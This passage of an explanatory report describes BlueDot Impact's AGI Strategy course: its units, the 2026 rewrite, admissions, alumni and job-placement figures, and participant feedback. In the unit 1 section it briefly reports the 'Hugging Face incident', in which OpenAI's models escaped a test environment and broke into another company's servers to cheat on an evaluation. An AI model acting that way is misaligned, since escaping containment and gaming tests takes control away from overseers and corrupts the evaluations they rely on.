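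Buterin later applied the idea to AI 2027, in which a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he points out that cancer and ageing are cured by January 2029 in the same scenario. He argues that a world with such advanced medicine should also have wearable devices that make and inject treatments for new infections. This is a good objection to a story in which only attackers benefit from progress, but the defence would have to reach billions of people before an attack that may need to succeed only once.

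Of the unit's required readings, d/acc deals most directly with concentrated power. *A Playbook for Securing AI* rejects both government control of AGI and rule by a well-meaning superintelligence, and sides with Buterin for this reason. But air filters and secure software are of limited help against a government that turns its police on its citizens. *How to Make the Future Better* sets out more relevant aims: stopping democracies from becoming autocratic, making it harder for existing autocracies to entrench themselves with AI, and preventing them from dominating the world after AGI. Courts, legislatures, armed forces and diplomats would have to do most of this work.

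BlueDot Impact's original framework included such work. Its "adapt" layer included new forms of governance, and its "detect" layer included the auditing of models. When BlueDot moved to a three-layer framework, it made most of this material optional. The required reading then explained the dangers of AI itself better than the dangers of people using obedient AI to do harm.

### Unit 5: the action plan

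In the last unit, participants spent 35 minutes choosing a focus, an hour studying it, and an hour and ten minutes making a plan. They started from Dewi Erwan's Personal Action Plan Template, a ten-minute read. BlueDot also used this template in *Unit 6*, the last unit of its technical course. Between 12 March and 2 April 2026, BlueDot added an optional one-page proposal that participants with a project in mind could show to a potential funder or collaborator.

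*Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy Course*, by a microbiologist in Nigeria, gives an example of what this could lead to. The author began with a vague interest in using genetic sequencing to prepare for pandemics and ended with a project to sample rural areas that have no disease monitoring, using a solar-powered mobile laboratory. The author credits the course with narrowing the idea, but had not found anyone in biosecurity who was interested in it.

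People already in a relevant job may find the last step easier. Khullani Abdullahi's *AGI Strategy for Leaders in Government* adapts the course for state and local officials in the United States and ends with a session on turning the material into legislation.

BlueDot offered a separate self-paced project, *Personal Theory of Impact*, for graduates who still didn't know what to do. It asked them to read about one area, talk to people who work in it and try some of the work, then write one or two pages on what they would do with six months of full-time work. BlueDot asked for at least 20 hours over two weeks, about seven times what unit 5 allowed.

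## The rewritten course and its results by December 2026

BlueDot kept the five-unit structure but had rewritten most of units 1 to 4 by 27 September 2026. The new version probably appeared after 7 August, when *Your local AI safety hub needs a goal* (2026), by Li-Lian Ang, who looks after BlueDot's course infrastructure, still linked to the four old threat options. The table starts from the outline BlueDot was using in April.

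| Unit | April 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Racing to a Better Future | The Race to AGI, with a new part on the Hugging Face incident |
| 2 | Drivers of AI Progress | Same title, with a new part on what increasingly capable systems can do |
| 3 | Pathways to Harm: one threat chosen from four | Pathways to Harm: loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse |
| 4 | Defence in Depth: three layers | Strategies for the AGI Transition |
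| 5 | Start Contributing | Nearly unchanged, with a new list of programmes to try next |

BlueDot Impact doesn't appear to have explained the changes, so any account of its reasons is inference from the titles.

The biggest change is in unit 3. BlueDot dropped the word "option" from the titles, so everyone presumably now studies all three threats instead of picking one. That gives a group more to discuss but leaves less time for each subject. BlueDot still asks for three hours of preparation per unit, and unit 3 has five parts, so each part would average 36 minutes, compared with 45 to 85 minutes for each of the old options.

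Oddly, none of the four options in the spring course was devoted to loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Participants read about misaligned AI while they mapped threats, but many experts in the 2024 interviews thought loss of control was the main danger. The rewritten course no longer has separate parts on gradual disempowerment and infrastructure collapse, though BlueDot may have covered them under the other threats.

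Unit 4 now covers the technical challenge, "Pacing and alternative strategies" and objections, and it ends with the participant's own assessment of the situation. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI develops. In the spring, the open letter calling for a treaty shared a 30-minute slot with another reading, so pacing probably gets much more time now. Participants also face a harder choice than before. Someone could support all three of the old layers at once, but a government can't both slow its AI companies down and have them race ahead of a rival. It is less clear whether the unit deals any better with people who use obedient AI to seize power. All participants now study authoritarianism, but no title in unit 4 mentions courts, elections or other checks on a government.

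BlueDot used to make the strongest sceptical essays optional, and "Examining the objections" might correct that weakness, though the title could instead refer to objections to particular strategies. Participants reach it only after a unit on how AI could cause a catastrophe, and a sceptic would probably want it sooner.

Unit 1 used to open with 55 minutes on imagining a better future. It now opens with "What's at stake?" and closes with the Hugging Face incident, in which, as Ang describes it, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into another AI company's servers to cheat on an evaluation. According to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, Congressman Ted Lieu had already cited the incident when he introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. A real event gives newcomers something more concrete to argue about than a scenario, although BlueDot will have to replace it once it becomes outdated, as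 its optional essay on GPT-5 did.

### The usual first course, though not a required one

BlueDot originally intended AGI Strategy for leaders and entrepreneurs. By December 2026 the course page read "Most people start here", and the course's three intended audiences included newcomers and experienced professionals. Recent groups have included teachers, lawyers and community organisers. BlueDot describes the normal route as AGI Strategy followed by a specialised course. It sends people who are completely new to AI safety to a free 90-minute course first.

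How firmly BlueDot recommends taking AGI Strategy first depends on the next course. For the technical course, it strongly recommends AGI Strategy but doesn't require it, according to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*. Applicants do need a basic understanding of how developers train and fine-tune language models. The two-hour, self-paced AI Foundations course covers enough of this. AGI Strategy has no unit on it, so a participant could finish AGI Strategy and still need AI Foundations.

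BlueDot Impact has relaxed its advice about taking AGI Strategy before its governance course. In the first half of 2026, BlueDot's *Is the Frontier AI Governance course right for you?* called AGI Strategy "a prerequisite and not a ticket" and warned that BlueDot was rejecting about 75% of applicants. In July, BlueDot listed AGI Strategy as "recommended first". By late November, according to BlueDot's *Frontier AI Governance*, applicants needed no previous BlueDot course, though some familiarity with AI's capabilities and risks would help. The governance course had also grown from 25 hours to 40, so it may now teach some of the background itself.

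### Getting in, and where to go next

BlueDot Impact rejects more than half of applications to AGI Strategy. Its reviewers look for people who are already applying for jobs, writing, building something or talking to people in the field, and who have a more specific plan than "apply for fellowships". Reviewers have turned down people from prestigious institutions who sent three-word applications. BlueDot also asks applicants to consider whether they will act fully on the course within six months. The course is not suited to people who want help with corporate compliance or whose main interest is a topic like bias in hiring software.

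This is slightly at odds with the December course page, where BlueDot tells people who don't know their direction that the course is for finding one, and encourages people who doubt that they fit to apply anyway. The two messages are compatible if BlueDot cares more about energy than certainty. Still, someone with a demanding job who started worrying about AI last month will have less activity to show than a student with free evenings, but may have more to offer.

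The materials are free to read, so successful applicants mainly gain a discussion group, one-to-one advice and membership of BlueDot's community. Afterwards they can take a specialised course and, after the technical one, apply for a 30-hour project with an expert mentor. On the technical course, staff introduce promising participants to hiring managers and people who run fellowships. BlueDot also offers in-person programmes and grants of $20,000 to $200,000 for people who leave a job to enter the field. ML4Good (2026), which runs AI safety bootcamps for about 20 people at a time, cites completing a BlueDot course as an example of the first step it looks for in applicants.

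### How many people BlueDot has trained

BlueDot doesn't appear to have published how many people have enrolled in AGI Strategy, finished it or found work afterwards. Its totals cover all its courses together:

| When BlueDot used the figure | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 6,000+ | Alumni |
| First half of 2026 | 8,000+ | Members of its community |
| July 2026 | Over 5,000 | Professionals trained since 2022 |
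| November 2026 | 10,000+ | People who have taken its courses |
| December 2026 | 10,000+ | Alumni |
| December 2026 | 12,000 | People trained |

The alumni counts differ mostly because the total grew. The July figure of 5,000 is out of order because it was almost certainly old. A copy of BlueDot's home page in Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact* shows BlueDot already claiming more than 6,000 alumni on 20 March. The 5,000 figure also appeared beside a fundraising total of $35 million, which had reached $71 million by November.

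A timeline from BlueDot Impact lists 400 participants for 2022, 900 for 2023, 3,500 for 2024 and over 10,000 for 2026, but doesn't specify whether the earlier figures are yearly or running totals. They make more sense as running totals, because yearly figures would mean that BlueDot trained 4,800 people by the end of 2024 but not many more than 1,200 in the next fifteen months, even though it started running courses every month during that period.

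The December course page lists both "10,000+ alumni" and 12,000 people trained. Both can be true, since the smaller number may be older or "alumni" may exclude people who dropped out. BlueDot defines neither term, and it's unclear whether someone who takes two courses counts twice. Possible double counting matters more now that BlueDot encourages people to take AGI Strategy and then specialise.

### The claim about jobs

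BlueDot Impact claimed on its home page in November 2026 that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of completing a course. It did not define an impactful role or give the number of graduates or the response rate. The claim covers every course BlueDot runs, so the figure for AGI Strategy alone could be higher or lower. BlueDot had used the same 25% in March, when it had roughly 4,000 fewer alumni, so it may not have recalculated the figure.

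The 25% claim is hard to reconcile with BlueDot's other numbers. A quarter of the 8,000 people in its community around mid-year would be 2,000 in impactful roles by about year-end. Yet in November BlueDot Impact said that hundreds of its alumni were "now working on making AI go well", and the home page gave a total of only a few thousand people doing such work, alumni or not. The 25% probably describes a smaller group, perhaps people who finished a course and answered a survey. Alternatively, BlueDot may count many jobs as impactful that it wouldn't count as work on AI.

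If the figure comes from a survey, a low response rate could make it too high, because people with good news are usually more likely to reply. Suppose 1,000 people graduate, 400 reply, and 100 of those have found a suitable job. BlueDot could truthfully report that 25% of respondents had found one, but if none of the other graduates had, the share of all graduates would be 10%.

Selection is a bigger problem, because BlueDot favours applicants who are already looking for roles and expect to act within six months, then reports how many have a role within six months. As with the old alignment course, there is no comparison group to show how many would have found roles without the course, and this time BlueDot didn't say how many participants already worked in the field when they started.

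BlueDot could estimate the course's effect on finding roles much better by comparing applicants it narrowly accepts with those it narrowly rejects. If, say, 25% of the accepted group and 20% of the rejected group found roles, the course, including its community and advice, would account for about five percentage points. The comparison would be imperfect because rejected applicants can study the same material for free, but it would still be far more informative than the 25% alone.

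The course page lists 25 organisations where alumni work, including Anthropic, RAND and the European Commission. The list omits how many alumni work at each, which courses they took and whether they already had the job, so it is limited evidence of the course's results.

### What participants thought

Few participants have written publicly about AGI Strategy, and people who write about a course are rarely typical of those who took it. The Nigerian microbiologist who wrote *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy Course* liked that the course treats AGI as a matter of incentives and institutions as well as technology. The microbiologist also valued that participants couldn't "just sit with the ideas" and had to turn them into a project.

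The main criticism was that the Global South was overlooked. Much discussion of AGI strategy assumes strong institutions, reliable infrastructure and governments that can coordinate, which many countries lack. In places without sewers, for example, health authorities can't look for new diseases in wastewater. The author argues that if AGI is a global coordination problem, leaving out large parts of the world is a strategic mistake as well as an unfair one.

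A reader who labels data in Korean for AI companies replied with a similar complaint that safety tests assume the same criteria work in every language. Most countries will use models that companies built and tested elsewhere, and won't have the means to check whether the tests are valid locally.

The reader also asked what someone would miss by studying the curriculum alone. The author mentioned exchanging ideas with other participants and thought most people would enjoy joining a group, but was still unsure how useful the community was and felt it was biased towards certain kinds of people and places. This is one person's impression, but it bears on the value of a place on the course because the community is much of what BlueDot offers beyond the free readings.

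The September rewrite doesn't obviously answer the criticism, because no title mentions poorer countries and BlueDot's governance course draws heavily on American examples. Some of BlueDot's staff are thinking about the wider problem. Ang, who advises graduates around the world, argues that countries without leading AI companies need their own strategies and local centres to develop them. Ang's options range from protecting infrastructure, which seems more relevant to rural Nigeria, to an alliance that would spend $500 billion over four years on its own advanced model.

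### Courses that other people run

BlueDot Impact lets anyone use the curriculum. Under terms it published on 14 February 2026, groups can adapt the reading lists, exercises and discussion guides if they credit BlueDot and make clear that they are running the course themselves. For official local groups, BlueDot pays an experienced facilitator, puts every participant through its normal application process and cancels if too few pass. Only official participants get the certificate, access to its community and career support.

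Dillan, who has a non-technical background and had recently hosted a day of an AI safety hackathon in London, applied to AGI Strategy to understand the field and discuss it with other students, but didn't get a place. Dillan responded by announcing two independent online groups for the week of 31 August 2026 in *Reading group for BlueDot AGI Strategy curriculum*. Each would cover a unit a day in an hour-long call, half the length of BlueDot's own. Dillan also wanted practice as a facilitator. This is close to the initiative BlueDot says it selects for, so either the application didn't convey it or BlueDot had stronger candidates.

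Other versions of the course change its setting or content. One in-person group keeps BlueDot's five-week timetable, according to its *Course Intake Form*. Abdullahi made larger changes for American state and local officials, cutting the weekly meeting to 90 minutes and adding material on how the loss of white-collar jobs affects tax revenue. Those officials also study a federal framework for managing AI risk, which is closer to the compliance training that BlueDot tells applicants to find elsewhere. Abdullahi's session titles follow the units from before the rewrite, and other groups may keep teaching the old version for some time.

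According to Ang, weekly reading groups using curricula such as AGI Strategy have also helped local AI safety centres grow. BlueDot asks independent organisers to report how many people finish and whether anyone stood out. It doesn't seem to have published these reports, so nobody outside BlueDot can say how many people have studied the curriculum without joining one of its courses.

### Twenty-five hours out of a hundred

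In *What even is a generalist?*, published on 12 August 2026, Ang estimates that "classic generalists", a common type of newcomer, need about 100 hours of deep engagement to get started. They are quick learners with broad skills but no deep expertise and no background in AI safety. They need the time to understand the problem, what success would look like and why progress is difficult, and to get to know the organisations involved. Ang thinks a structured course may suit them best.

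AGI Strategy would supply a quarter of that time. Adding the technical course and the mentored project would bring the total to 85 hours, while adding the governance course instead would bring it to 65. The rest would have to come from reading, events or independent projects. The estimate is a rule of thumb, and Ang doesn't apply it to everyone. Someone who has grown a company from five people to fifty has experience that few people in AI safety have had the chance to gain. Ang advises that person to show that they care about AI safety and that their skills transfer, and then to start applying for jobs.
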